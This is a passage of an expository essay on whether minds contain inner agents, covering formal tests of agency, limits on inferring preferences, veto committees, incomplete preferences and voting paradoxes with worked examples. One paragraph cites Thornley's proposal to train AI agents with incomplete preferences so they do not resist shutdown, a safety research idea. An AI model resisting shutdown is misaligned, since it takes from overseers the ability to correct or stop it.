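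De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble (2007) object, in *Beyond persons*, that only a whole organism has states that are genuinely about the world, and that whatever meaning we find in its parts derives from the whole. One of their examples is a simulated creature that Randall Beer evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Beer explained its movements through the dynamics of its neural network and its surroundings, without appealing to internal representations. They reply that this explanation makes sense only because we already understand the whole creature as telling circles from diamonds.

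This objection is strong against the claim that Hunger wants a curry, because it takes a whole person to recognise, order and eat one. It is weaker against the claim that Hunger works to keep blood sugar up, because that describes what a part does to its own surroundings, which are inside the body.

### Weighing an agent against a device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's comparison into a calculation. A device hypothesis states directly how a system responds to its inputs. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available action to achieve it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each hypothesis, given the system's past behaviour.

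Three of Dennett's cases show when it helps to describe something as having a goal. Saying that a thrown stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's physics does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "start heating if it's too cold", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room near the right temperature". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play well by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

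In the most general version of the method, a hypothesis that takes L bits to state starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so every extra bit halves it. If the hypothesis gives each of n observed actions a probability of q, its final weight is 2^(−L) × qⁿ. Taking logarithms turns this into a total cost in bits, where lower is better:

cost = L − n log₂ q.

Suppose that we watch Builder make 20 moves. The agent hypothesis, "it is trying to make a tower", takes 5 bits to state and gives each move a probability of 0.95. A device hypothesis, in the form of a table of responses to different arrangements of blocks, takes 12 bits and gives each move 0.99. (The numbers are invented.)

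| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Bits for the 20 moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: trying to make a tower | 5 | 1.48 | 6.48 |
| Device: table of responses | 12 | 0.29 | 12.29 |
| Device: simple reflex | 2 | 0.29 | 2.29 |

The agent hypothesis beats the table by 5.81 bits, or odds of about 56 to 1, even though the table predicts each move slightly better. Suppose somebody then thinks of a reflex, "put any loose block on top", which takes only 2 bits and also gives each move a probability of 0.99. The reflex beats the agent hypothesis by 4.19 bits, or about 18 to 1. Builder's behaviour hasn't changed, so the strength of the case for calling it an agent depends on how good the rival explanations are.

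Longer observation can also change which hypothesis is favoured. The table gains about 0.06 bits on the agent hypothesis with every move, so if both kept predicting as well as they have so far, the table would overtake it after about 118 moves.

Orseau and colleagues tried a version of this on a triangle moving around a simulated maze with four balloons. In their device hypotheses, the triangle reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move. In their agent hypotheses, it is heading for one of the balloons.

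- When it went straight to a balloon, the agent hypotheses won by nearly 1,000 to 1.
- When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away, they won by even more, because the balloon was so hard to reach that getting there at all was good evidence of a goal.
- When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device hypotheses won.
- When it turned away from one balloon and went to another, the agent hypotheses won only if they allowed for a change of goal.
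- When it moved at random, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, though neither kind of hypothesis predicted its moves well.

Orseau and colleagues think that "turn right at a wall" explains everything the wall-following triangle does, and that noticing this makes it less tempting to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls". That seems correct, but their experiment couldn't have shown that the triangle had this goal, because the four balloons were the only goals it considered. A theorist who tests whether Hunger is an agent also has to guess its possible goals, and may guess wrongly.

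### Changing what actions do

These comparisons use only what a system has done. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that such a comparison could mistake a rock for an agent if it happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because it would be perfect for stopping the water. They add that the method struggles with systems that have only a few possible behaviours, because each behaviour already has a very short description.

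"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent under this definition.

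Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of an icy row of three. The mouse chooses left or right, and it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now reduce the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four.

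A further experiment can separate ends from means by making the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. The mouse will then stop adjusting to changes in the ice if it cared about its position only as a way of reaching cheese, but will go on adjusting if it liked the right-hand square for its own sake.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it as one agent. Similarly, they say that most programs that learn from reward stop adapting when their training ends, so the agent is the training process rather than the finished program.

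This test is stricter than Minsky's test for a goal. The system that regulates a baby's temperature has a goal in Minsky's sense. But if shivering began to cool the baby, a system with fixed responses would go on shivering, and only evolution could correct it. The program with four stored numbers passes the test as long as it keeps learning. If drinking became the rewarding thing to do when the program was hungry, its estimates would change, and so would its choices.

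Kenton and colleagues also apply their method to a program with two parts, a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor that uses those estimates to choose actions. The method identifies both parts as agents, but with different aims. The actor's utility is Y, the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the reward that follows, so its aim is accuracy rather than reward. For example, it scores −9 if it estimates 7 and the reward is 10. The actor responds to changes in the world only through changes in the critic's estimates. Kenton and colleagues accept as accurate, too, a coarser description of the same program, which shows just one agent trying to influence the reward. So a whole can be an agent while its parts are agents with other aims.

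The method's results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out a system's real aim, the method will treat whatever leads to that aim as the aim. It also counts two agents as one when they have exactly the same utility, so it might not distinguish two parts of a mind with a common goal.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more basic problem. The method treats some variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as "mechanisms" that determine how other variables behave, but it doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Modellers can write essentially the same model with or without these variables, and the method finds an agent in one version and none in the other. This is a serious fault in the algorithm but a less serious one in the idea behind it, because an experimenter can move the cheese and watch the mouse without drawing a diagram.

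### Preferences or mistakes

Even if a part passes these tests, it may be hard to say what it prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the difficulty remains for an observer who knows exactly what a system would do in every situation. They divide the system into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy, p(R), and includes any errors and biases. The observer knows only the policy and has to infer both R and p from it.

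Suppose that Hunger always chooses curry over soup and salad, and soup over salad. There are at least four ways to interpret this:

- Hunger likes curry best and salad least, and chooses well.
- Hunger likes salad best and curry least, and makes the worst possible choice every time.
- Hunger wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- Hunger wants only to do whatever it does, as in the recipe for fitting a utility function to anything.

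Armstrong and Mindermann prove that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, can't be relied on to leave only the sensible interpretation, provided that simplicity is measured in a reasonable language. Reversing both the reward function and the planner turns liking curry and choosing well into liking salad and choosing badly. This leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the description. The interpretations on which Hunger wants nothing, or only wants to do what it does, are close to the simplest possible, because any explanation must contain enough information to produce the policy, and these contain very little else.

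They also argue, without proving it, that the interpretation people would find reasonable is more complicated than these, because it has to record when the system makes mistakes and how large they are. This is plausible for a whole person, whose biases are many and irregular, but much less so for a part that ranks three meals. The argument from reversal still applies, however simple the part is.

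People who say that calling Hunger an agent is just a manner of speaking mean that Hunger wants nothing, so that interpretation matters most here. Orseau and colleagues could reject the equivalent claim about their triangle because they allowed devices to react only to the next square and the last move. They point out that a device written in a general programming language can contain a program that works out what an agent would do. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that program to the description, which limits how strongly behaviour can favour the agent hypothesis. They suggest counting computing time as well as length, which weakens this limit, but Armstrong and Mindermann find that similar measures don't remove the problem they study.

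An assumption about what counts as roughly rational, or about which wants are likely, does help. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think that people usually agree about one another's preferences because they share these assumptions. The tests of agency already use some of them. Orseau and colleagues assume that agents are approximately rational, and Kenton and colleagues prove their main result for agents that choose optimally. Without such an assumption, moving the cheese can't show whether the mouse likes cheese or hates it and always runs the wrong way, because the mouse would respond identically in either case. Dennett makes this kind of assumption when he tells us to attribute the desires that a system ought to have, starting with survival, food and comfort.

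Looking inside the system can also help identify its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Her decision procedure would show which, because in the first case it uses the cards and she stays in if she is likely to win, while in the second it uses Bob's behaviour and she stays in if she is likely to lose. But this works only if we know which symbols in the procedure stand for the cards and which for Bob's behaviour, which is hard to tell in a brain because neurons aren't labelled.

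### A part seen only through the whole

The problem gets worse when the only evidence about a part is its effect on the person. Two parts can contribute to the same totals in many ways, and allowing for mistakes adds more. Suppose that the person chooses whichever option x has the highest value of

s₁u₁(x) + s₂u₂(x) + … + sₙuₙ(x),

where uᵢ is the utility function of part i, and sᵢ is +1 if the part pushes the person towards what it prefers and −1 if it pushes the wrong way. Reversing both sᵢ and uᵢ leaves that part's contribution unchanged. With ten parts, this gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 interpretations of the same choices, even if a neuroscientist has measured every contribution exactly.

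It is natural to assume that every part pushes towards what it prefers. This is reasonable for a part like Hunger, because we know from biology what its job is, and that suggests what it ought to want. The assumption is harder to justify for a part that a theorist has introduced only to explain someone's choices, as in committee models, because we have no other way of knowing what its job is.

Better evidence would come from interfering with the part itself. Suppose a strong signal from Hunger normally makes the person eat, and an experimenter reverses the connection so that a strong signal prevents eating. If Hunger is just an alarm, its signal will keep getting stronger as the body runs short of food, but if it adapts to get the person fed, it will eventually learn to signal less. This applies the test from *Discovering Agents* to a part, and it requires measuring Hunger's own signal. Someone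 who watched only the person might see them start eating again, but couldn't tell whether Hunger had adapted or another part had taken over its job.

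## Can inconsistent or incomplete choices be explained by several inner agents?

Nobody can rewire Hunger in an ordinary person, and for many supposed parts of a mind nobody knows which connections to change. But people can observe the person's choices. When these fit no single ranking, several rankings may lie behind them. Ben can't compare salad with curry or soup, so perhaps one part of him favours salad and another favours curry. Carla's preferences are circular, so perhaps different parts of her win on different menus. A committee model makes this guess precise by describing one chooser as several subagents, each with a consistent ranking, and adding a rule for joint decisions.

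### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagines someone who won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. They will swap plain cheese for either, and either for a pizza with both toppings. This person isn't indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom, since an indifferent person would be willing to swap back and forth if swapping were free.

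John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency and AI alignment, shows that a committee of two would behave in the same way if one member cared only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member's utility | Mushroom member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee makes a swap only if it lowers neither member's utility and raises at least one. It swaps cheese for pepperoni because that changes the utilities from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The pepperoni member vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, which would change them from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse.

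We could instead give the whole person one set of numbers and use those numbers only where the person has a preference. Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function. But, as with Ben's salad, any such numbers suggest a judgement the person hasn't made. The committee represents the refusal to swap as a fact about the person rather than a gap in our knowledge.

According to Wentworth, vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite list of options. Vetoes can't represent Carla's cyclic preferences, however many members we add to the committee. Every swap the committee accepts makes some member better off and none worse off. If a series of these swaps led back to the original meal, some member would have to value that meal more than it did at the start, which is impossible. The veto model is testable because a single reliable cycle would refute it.

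The model also doesn't cover choices where there is no current option to keep. Suppose Ben has to order one dish at a restaurant. He has no dish yet, so the vetoes don't determine what he orders.

### The least number of members

Adding a copy of an existing member to a committee changes nothing, so the informative number is the smallest one that works. Mathematicians call this the order dimension of the preferences, the least number of rankings such that the person prefers one option to another exactly when every ranking places the first above the second.

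Ana's complete ranking of lunches has dimension 1, while Ben's preferences have dimension 2. From best to worst, one member can rank the meals curry, soup, salad, and the other can rank them salad, curry, soup. They agree only that curry is better than soup, which is Ben's one firm preference.

Now suppose a person likes adding any topping to a pizza, but won't give up any topping to get others. Two members are enough for two toppings, but not for three. The person won't swap a pizza with only pepperoni for one with mushrooms and olives, so some member must rank pepperoni alone above mushrooms and olives together. Similarly, some member must rank mushrooms alone above pepperoni and olives, and some member must rank olives alone above pepperoni and mushrooms.

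No member can have two of these rankings. A member with the first must rank pepperoni alone above mushrooms alone, because no member thinks adding olives makes a pizza worse. A member with the second must rank them the other way round. The committee therefore needs three members. By the same argument, it needs ten members for ten toppings, even though ten toppings make 1,024 different pizzas. In this example, the order dimension is the number of things the person cares about separately, which is roughly what a theorist looking for parts would hope to find. With infinitely many options, though, the dimension can be infinite.

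Wentworth also uses vetoes to model preferences that depend on the past. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston if they have just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if they have just come from Philadelphia. We can split "New York" into two states, one for each route. The person can't move directly from one version of New York to the other, so they have no preference between them, and a committee whose members have vetoes can represent this missing preference.

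His main example is a financial market. Even if every trader has a utility function, the market as a whole generally doesn't, because its holdings at given prices depend on which traders grew rich earlier. A mind with Minsky's inner marketplace could behave like this too. If Hunger had spent most of its currency by noon, the person might turn down a lunch they would have accepted on another day, even though no part's preferences had changed.

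But splitting states has the same drawback as redescribing options. With enough splitting, even Carla's cycle disappears, and the model loses its only prediction.

### Agreement about gambles

Economists have a counterpart of the veto committee for risky options. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published it in 2004, in a paper on expected utility without completeness. They keep the other conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and ask what remains. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, states the result for the case that covers any finite list of prizes. If preferences over lotteries are transitive, continuous and independent, then there is a set U of utility functions such that

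x ≽ y if and only if the expected value of u(x) is at least that of u(y), for every u in U.

If the set contains only one function, this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. With infinitely many prizes, the conditions no longer guarantee that such a set exists.

Suppose that two utility functions represent Ben.

| Meal | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 1 | 1/2 |
| Soup | 1/2 | 0 |
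| Salad | 0 | 1 |

Ben can't compare salad with soup, because the two functions rank them in opposite orders. But he prefers a fair coin toss between curry and salad to a certain bowl of soup. The toss is worth 1/2 on the first function, the same as the soup, and 3/4 on the second, where the soup is worth 0. A lottery that gives curry with probability p and salad otherwise is worth p on the first function and 1 − p/2 on the second, so Ben ranks it at least as high as soup when p is 1/2 or more. When p is lower, he can't compare them. An experimenter who found this threshold would learn where soup lies between salad and curry on the first function, which Ben's choices among ordinary meals could not reveal.

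Even if we knew every choice Ben would make among lotteries, we couldn't tell how many members he has. We could add a third function halfway between the first two, with curry at 3/4, soup at 1/4 and salad at 1/2. Whenever the first two rank a pair of lotteries the same way, the third does too, so adding it changes none of Ben's preferences. The same is true if we add every possible weighted average of the two.

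The members' preferences are also harder to identify when nobody supplies the probabilities. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, drops completeness from a theory in which choosers have their own probabilities, and finds that a set of expected utilities again represents the preferences. But these utilities can depend on the state of the world. For example, a member that puts a lot of weight on what happens when it rains may think rain is likely, or may care more about its meals on wet days. Nau needs a stronger assumption to separate every member's beliefs from its tastes.

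### Do vetoes waste opportunities?

Wentworth originally held that a veto committee wastes nothing, and so could survive natural selection or market competition as well as any utility maximiser. He later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine sharing a pizza. They agree that sausage is the best topping and cheese the worst, but disagree about the three in between.

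| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they start with mushroom and these are the only swaps on offer, they keep mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that they sign a contract in advance, in which each gives up his veto in return for the other doing the same. The pair then rank pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

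This works only if both swaps come up often enough. Suppose that on two evenings out of ten they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other eight they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both always gave up their vetoes, David would end up worse off. They can fix this by drawing lots when they sign the contract, so that John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 1/4.

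| Arrangement | Expected evenings with mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 2 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 26 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 2 | 8 | 26 | 22 |
| David gives his up with probability 1/4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 28 |

The last arrangement leaves the expected number of anchovy pizzas at eight and turns two mushroom pizzas into pepperoni, so both expect to gain.

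Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever preferences are "strongly incomplete", meaning that someone prefers one option to another but can't compare either with a third. Ben, for example, prefers curry to soup but can't compare either with salad. Once no such pattern remains, a single utility function can rank the options in groups, treating everything within a group as equal. They conclude that a committee has an incentive to turn itself into a single utility maximiser. They present the argument as a sketch and note that it assumes the members have the same beliefs about which swaps will come up.

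The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a practical reason to resist this conclusion. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proposes training artificial agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they remain useful without resisting shutdown. The proposal might fail if such agents tended to complete their preferences. Thornley replies that the committee's rule is to blame for the mushroom pizza, and that a chooser with the same gaps in its preferences could use a better rule. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops such a rule and proves theorems about it.

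Under Petersen's rule, the chooser compares whole plans. It may follow any plan that is acceptable now, as long as no plan available to it earlier was strictly better. Suppose the pair have mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. Keeping the mushroom is worse for both than the plan that ends with pepperoni, so the rule excludes it. They may end with either anchovy or pepperoni, and they don't need a preference between the two.

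The rule also works in the other direction. If they have given up pepperoni for anchovy, they won't then accept mushroom, even though they have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, because they could have kept pepperoni, which they strictly prefer to mushroom. Petersen proves that a chooser that follows the rule never ends up with a plan strictly worse than another it could have chosen, and extends this result to uncertain outcomes.

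The two sides disagree because they make different assumptions about foresight. Wentworth and Lorell's committee judges each swap separately and keeps what it has unless the swap is an immediate improvement. Thornley and Petersen assume that the chooser looks ahead. Thornley argues that a chooser with foresight doesn't need a contract, and that one without foresight never notices what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

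Wentworth and Lorell admit it is odd that their members are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign contracts. They reply that a designer, or evolution, might supply the foresight. This seems right for the simplest parts of a mind, such as Minsky's difference-engines. These can't plan several steps ahead, but learning could still remove vetoes that keep the whole creature from getting food. The whole person can plan, and so has less need of such a change.

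Wentworth has also objected that a chooser that looks ahead may still not know which swaps it will be offered. Thornley answers that it can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. Suppose that if the pair accept anchovy, they will be offered a swap to pepperoni with probability q. If they plan to take that swap, accepting anchovy is worth 1 + 2q to John, who values the mushroom at 2, and 3 − q to David, who values it at 1. When q is at least 1/2, accepting is no worse for John and better for David, so they shouldn't keep the mushroom. When q is lower, John expects to lose from accepting and David expects to gain, so keeping the mushroom isn't a mistake by their shared standard.

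The ten evenings are a harder case, because the pair cannot get from mushroom to pepperoni on any single evening. Refusing every swap is never a mistake if they plan each evening separately, but it is a mistake if they plan all ten together, because they could always accept the anchovy and take the pepperoni on two evenings out of eight. That plan has the same effect as the contract. In his discussion with Petersen, Wentworth argues on similar grounds that a chooser that follows the rule settles on a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete.

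Petersen replies that following one plan doesn't reveal a preference for it. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but if we put it back at the start it might go to the water. He also considers choosers who discover options they hadn't known about, and shows that some of their gaps will last however many choices they face. This result assumes that the options divide into groups, and that two options are comparable exactly when they belong to the same group. Ben's lunches meet this condition, but the pizzas don't, because cheese is comparable with both pepperoni and mushroom, which aren't comparable with each other.

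Unlike the other rule, Petersen's also allows the pair to swap their mushroom for anchovy and stop there, even though John thinks anchovy is worse. If John had a real veto, he would prevent this. Petersen's rule therefore makes more sense for one chooser with gaps in its preferences than for a group whose members each protect their own interests, and Petersen says that his results don't rely on subagents.

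### A ranking for every menu

Vetoes can't explain a cycle, but a majority vote among three members with consistent rankings can. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider an even more permissive rule, in which one ranking alone determines the pick from each menu, but the ranking can differ between menus. Given what someone picks from every possible menu, they look for a list of rankings such that each pick is the best option on its menu according to at least one of them.

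A single ranking can explain someone's choices only if the option they pick from a menu is also their pick from every smaller menu that contains it. Kalai and colleagues use an old example of a diner who breaks this rule. He orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frogs' legs. Two rankings explain his choices, one for menus with frogs' legs and one for menus without. This explanation is reasonable because a restaurant that serves frogs' legs may well have a better cook.

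Carla also needs two rankings. Suppose she picks curry from all three meals. One ranking can be curry, soup, salad, which accounts for that choice and for her picking curry over soup and soup over salad. The other can be salad, soup, curry, which accounts for her picking salad over curry. So we could describe Carla as two selves with exactly opposite tastes, one of which takes control only when the choice is between curry and salad.

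The same trick works for anyone. Kalai and colleagues prove that n − 1 rankings can explain any choices whatever from menus made up of n options:

1. Choose some option, b, that the person doesn't pick from the full menu.
2. For each of the other n − 1 options, write a ranking with that option first and b second.
3. If the person picks anything other than b from a menu, the ranking that begins with that option explains the choice.
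4. If the person picks b, the menu must lack at least one option, x. The ranking that begins with x explains the choice, because b is the best of what is left.

No pattern of choices can therefore prove a theorist wrong if they can add as many selves as they need. With four options, there are 20,736 possible patterns of choice. Only 24 of them fit a single ranking, but three selves can explain any of them, including one generated at random.

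Besides adding rankings, the theorist has to state which one controls each menu. Ten options make 1,013 menus with at least two options each, and the proof provides no simple rule for assigning them to the nine rankings. In the diner's case, the ranking depends only on whether there are frogs' legs. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this simplicity is part of the explanation's appeal, and that counting rankings is a crude way to judge it. A theory like Minsky's has an additional problem, because if the selves are simple but something has to recognise each menu and hand control to the right self, most of the intelligence may be in the part that the theory hasn't described.

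Limiting the number of selves makes the explanation partly testable again. As the number of options, n, grows, the share of choice patterns that need the full n − 1 rankings approaches 100%. A pattern of choices from twenty dishes that fits two or three rankings is therefore highly unusual, and predicting it in advance would give a theory some support.

Ambrus and Rozen (2014), in *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, study models in which the selves' utilities combine into a joint decision, in a way that can depend on the menu of options. They measure how irrational a pattern of choices is, and use this to calculate a minimum range of behaviour that n utility functions can explain. For models that are also scale-invariant, they find that a theorist generally needs at most five selves, or "reasons", for every "mistake", so fifteen selves will usually be enough to explain choices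 that contain three mistakes.

The result shows how tightly theorists must limit the number of selves for their theory to be falsifiable. Explaining three mistakes does little to support a theory that permits fifteen selves, whereas a theory limited to two could easily have failed to explain them. Theorists have to set the limit before looking at the choices, because adding selves until everything fits doesn't test the theory.

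### From behaviour to mechanism

A model with a small, fixed number of selves could pass such a test even if the person doesn't have that many parts. The number of rankings that fit someone's choices can be very different from the number of processes that produce those choices.

Kalai and colleagues describe two procedures that sound almost the same, which we can illustrate with two diners who both care about health and taste. The first orders the healthiest dish if it is healthy enough, and otherwise the tastiest. A single ranking explains everything he orders. It puts the sufficiently healthy dishes at the top in order of health, and the rest below them in order of taste.

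The second diner orders the healthiest dish unless it tastes too bad, in which case she orders the tastiest. Suppose soup is healthier than curry but less tasty, and tofu is the healthiest but tastes awful. She orders soup from a menu of soup and curry. If the menu also has tofu, the healthiest dish tastes too bad, so she orders curry. No single ranking of the dishes can explain both choices. Both diners have two concerns and a rule for switching between them, but the first diner's choices give us no reason to suspect it.

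The opposite error is also possible. A polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake has one ranking and one simple rule. But if each choice must be the top option in some ranking, explaining her choices from n slices takes log₂ n rankings, rounded up, which is 3 for eight slices and 10 for a thousand. Explaining a voter who always chooses the median candidate on a left-to-right scale takes more than 9,400 rankings when there are 10,000 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed considerations, pulling left and right on every choice, would explain the voter better.

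Incomplete preferences are just as ambiguous, because the same mathematics fits several interpretations. According to Danan, a set of utility functions might represent multiple selves, one person who is unsure of their own tastes, different ways of framing a decision, or an observer's limited knowledge of what someone wants.

Wentworth argues that his committee model gives a theoretical basis for the idea that people have many subagents, which negotiate over what the person does. He would bet that a complete scan of a human brain's connections would look more like several negotiating optimisers than a single one.

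One argument for several inner agents is evolutionary. If every part of a mind has a veto, the whole creature avoids circular preferences whatever the parts prefer, so a mutation can change one part's preferences without creating a cycle. But a single part that scores every option on a common scale avoids cycles just as well when its scores change. Worms and some bees do have circular preferences, so natural selection evidently doesn't eliminate every cycle. The mind may turn out to contain several agents, but the theorem adds little to the case for this, because it would apply equally to a brain with one chooser and some gaps in its preferences.

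Interfering with one concern at a time would provide better evidence. Suppose a drug removed a person's liking for pepperoni and changed nothing else. The two-member model predicts that they would swap pepperoni for mushroom but still refuse the reverse, and that they would no longer give up anything to get pepperoni instead of plain cheese. If this happened, we would know that the liking for pepperoni was a separate part of the mechanism. But it could still be a simple signal that some other part weighs against the liking for mushrooms. To count as an agent, it would have to adjust what it did in order to get pepperoni.

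## What do parts with preferences add up to?

Even if a person's mind contains several agents, each with a consistent ranking of the options, the person may not have a consistent ranking. Suppose Carla has three parts, Taste, Thrift and Health, and chooses between any two meals by a majority vote of those parts.

| Part | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | curry | soup | salad |
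| Thrift | soup | salad | curry |
| Health | salad | curry | soup |

Taste and Health prefer curry to soup, Taste and Thrift prefer soup to salad, and Thrift and Health prefer salad to curry. These are the same circular preferences that Carla reported on the lunch questionnaire, even though each part's own preferences are consistent.

Students of voting have known about this problem, the Condorcet paradox, since the eighteenth century. It is fairly rare with three parts and three options. Each part can rank the options in six ways without ties, and only 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle. But a theorist who can add parts can get any result. *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) proves that majority voting among consistent voters can produce any pattern of preferences. We can build such a pattern by adding parts in pairs. For example, one part ranks the meals curry,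 soup, salad, and another ranks them salad, curry, soup. Both prefer curry to soup, and their other preferences cancel out. Adding one such pair for each comparison gives us whatever pattern we like.

Carla still has to eat something, and if she compares two meals and then compares the winner with the third, her choice depends on which pair she compares first. Starting with soup and salad leads to curry, curry and soup to salad, and salad and curry to soup. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, count this among the penalties of circular preferences, since whoever sets the order of comparisons can decide the outcome. In a mind, a part that only controlled which meals came to mind first could have more influence than any of the three that vote.

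### Choosing a spouse by majority

Kenneth May tested whether people really choose like this. He asked 62 college students to choose among three hypothetical marriage partners.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. According to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 17 of the students (27%) had circular preferences, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. We would expect this from students who chose whichever candidate was better on two of the three qualities. If they had answered at random, about half of the circles would have gone the other way.

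Carelessness is harder to rule out. A student who meant to rank the candidates by any one quality, but slipped when comparing the best with the worst, would have produced the same circle. A slip on either of the other two pairs would have produced a consistent order that didn't match any single quality. If slips were equally likely on every pair, we would expect about 34 of these orders alongside the 17 circles. But only 45 students were consistent, and 21 of them ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent, leaving 24. So carelessness could explain all the circles only if nearly all of those 24 students had slipped too.

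May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that people who judge by many criteria will have circular preferences, and that utility theory can't describe them even approximately in many economic situations. His evidence is too weak for such a broad conclusion, since the choices were imaginary and only a minority of the students chose in circles. Wang, He and He (2021), in *Transitive mate preferences*, had people choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, for short and long relationships. Few participants produced circles, and models with transitive preferences fitted better overall. People may still choose by counting the qualities on which each candidate is better, because counting produces a circle only when the candidates' strengths conflict, as May arranged.

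Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone who compares options on twelve qualities and chooses one over another only if it is better on at least eleven. With twelve options, even this rule can produce a cycle of preferences. Requiring an option to be better on all twelve qualities would prevent cycles but leave many pairs unranked, as in a committee where every member has a veto.

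The students' answers also don't tell us that they had a part for each quality. A single part could do the counting.

### Arrow's theorem inside one head

Perhaps the parts could use a better rule than majority voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule has some serious drawback. *Arrow, Hausdorff, and Ambiguities in the Choice of Preferred States* (2019) lists four conditions that Arrow thought any acceptable voting procedure should meet. With parts in place of voters, and a rule that has to give the whole a complete and transitive ranking, they are:

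- The rule works whatever rankings the parts have.
- If every part prefers A to B, so does the whole.
- The whole's ranking of A and B depends only on how the parts rank A and B, and not on any third option.
- No part is a dictator, whose preferences always become the whole's.

No rule meets all four conditions when there are two or more parts and at least three options. But a mind may have good ways to avoid some of these conditions.

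One is to use more than rankings. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) notes that Arrow basically viewed a ranking as the most that anyone could elicit from an individual. Parts of one mind might share a common scale, such as Minsky's internal currency. Suppose that Carla's parts offer these amounts for each meal:

| Part | Curry | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Thrift | 0 | 3 | 2 |
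| Health | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 6 |

The parts' rankings are the same as before, but the totals give Carla a consistent ranking with curry first. But the units have to mean the same thing for every part. If we measured Thrift's offers in units a tenth of the size, they would be 0, 30 and 20, and soup would win with 36.

A mind can also have a dictator. Arrow excluded dictators because he was thinking about societies, where it matters that everyone has a say. It's much less obvious that Thrift must have a say in Carla's lunch. A fixed order of drives, which Sterelny thinks would work for most animals, is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense. If fleeing ranks above drinking, fleeing decides whenever it has a preference and drinking only breaks ties, so the animal's choices stay consistent.

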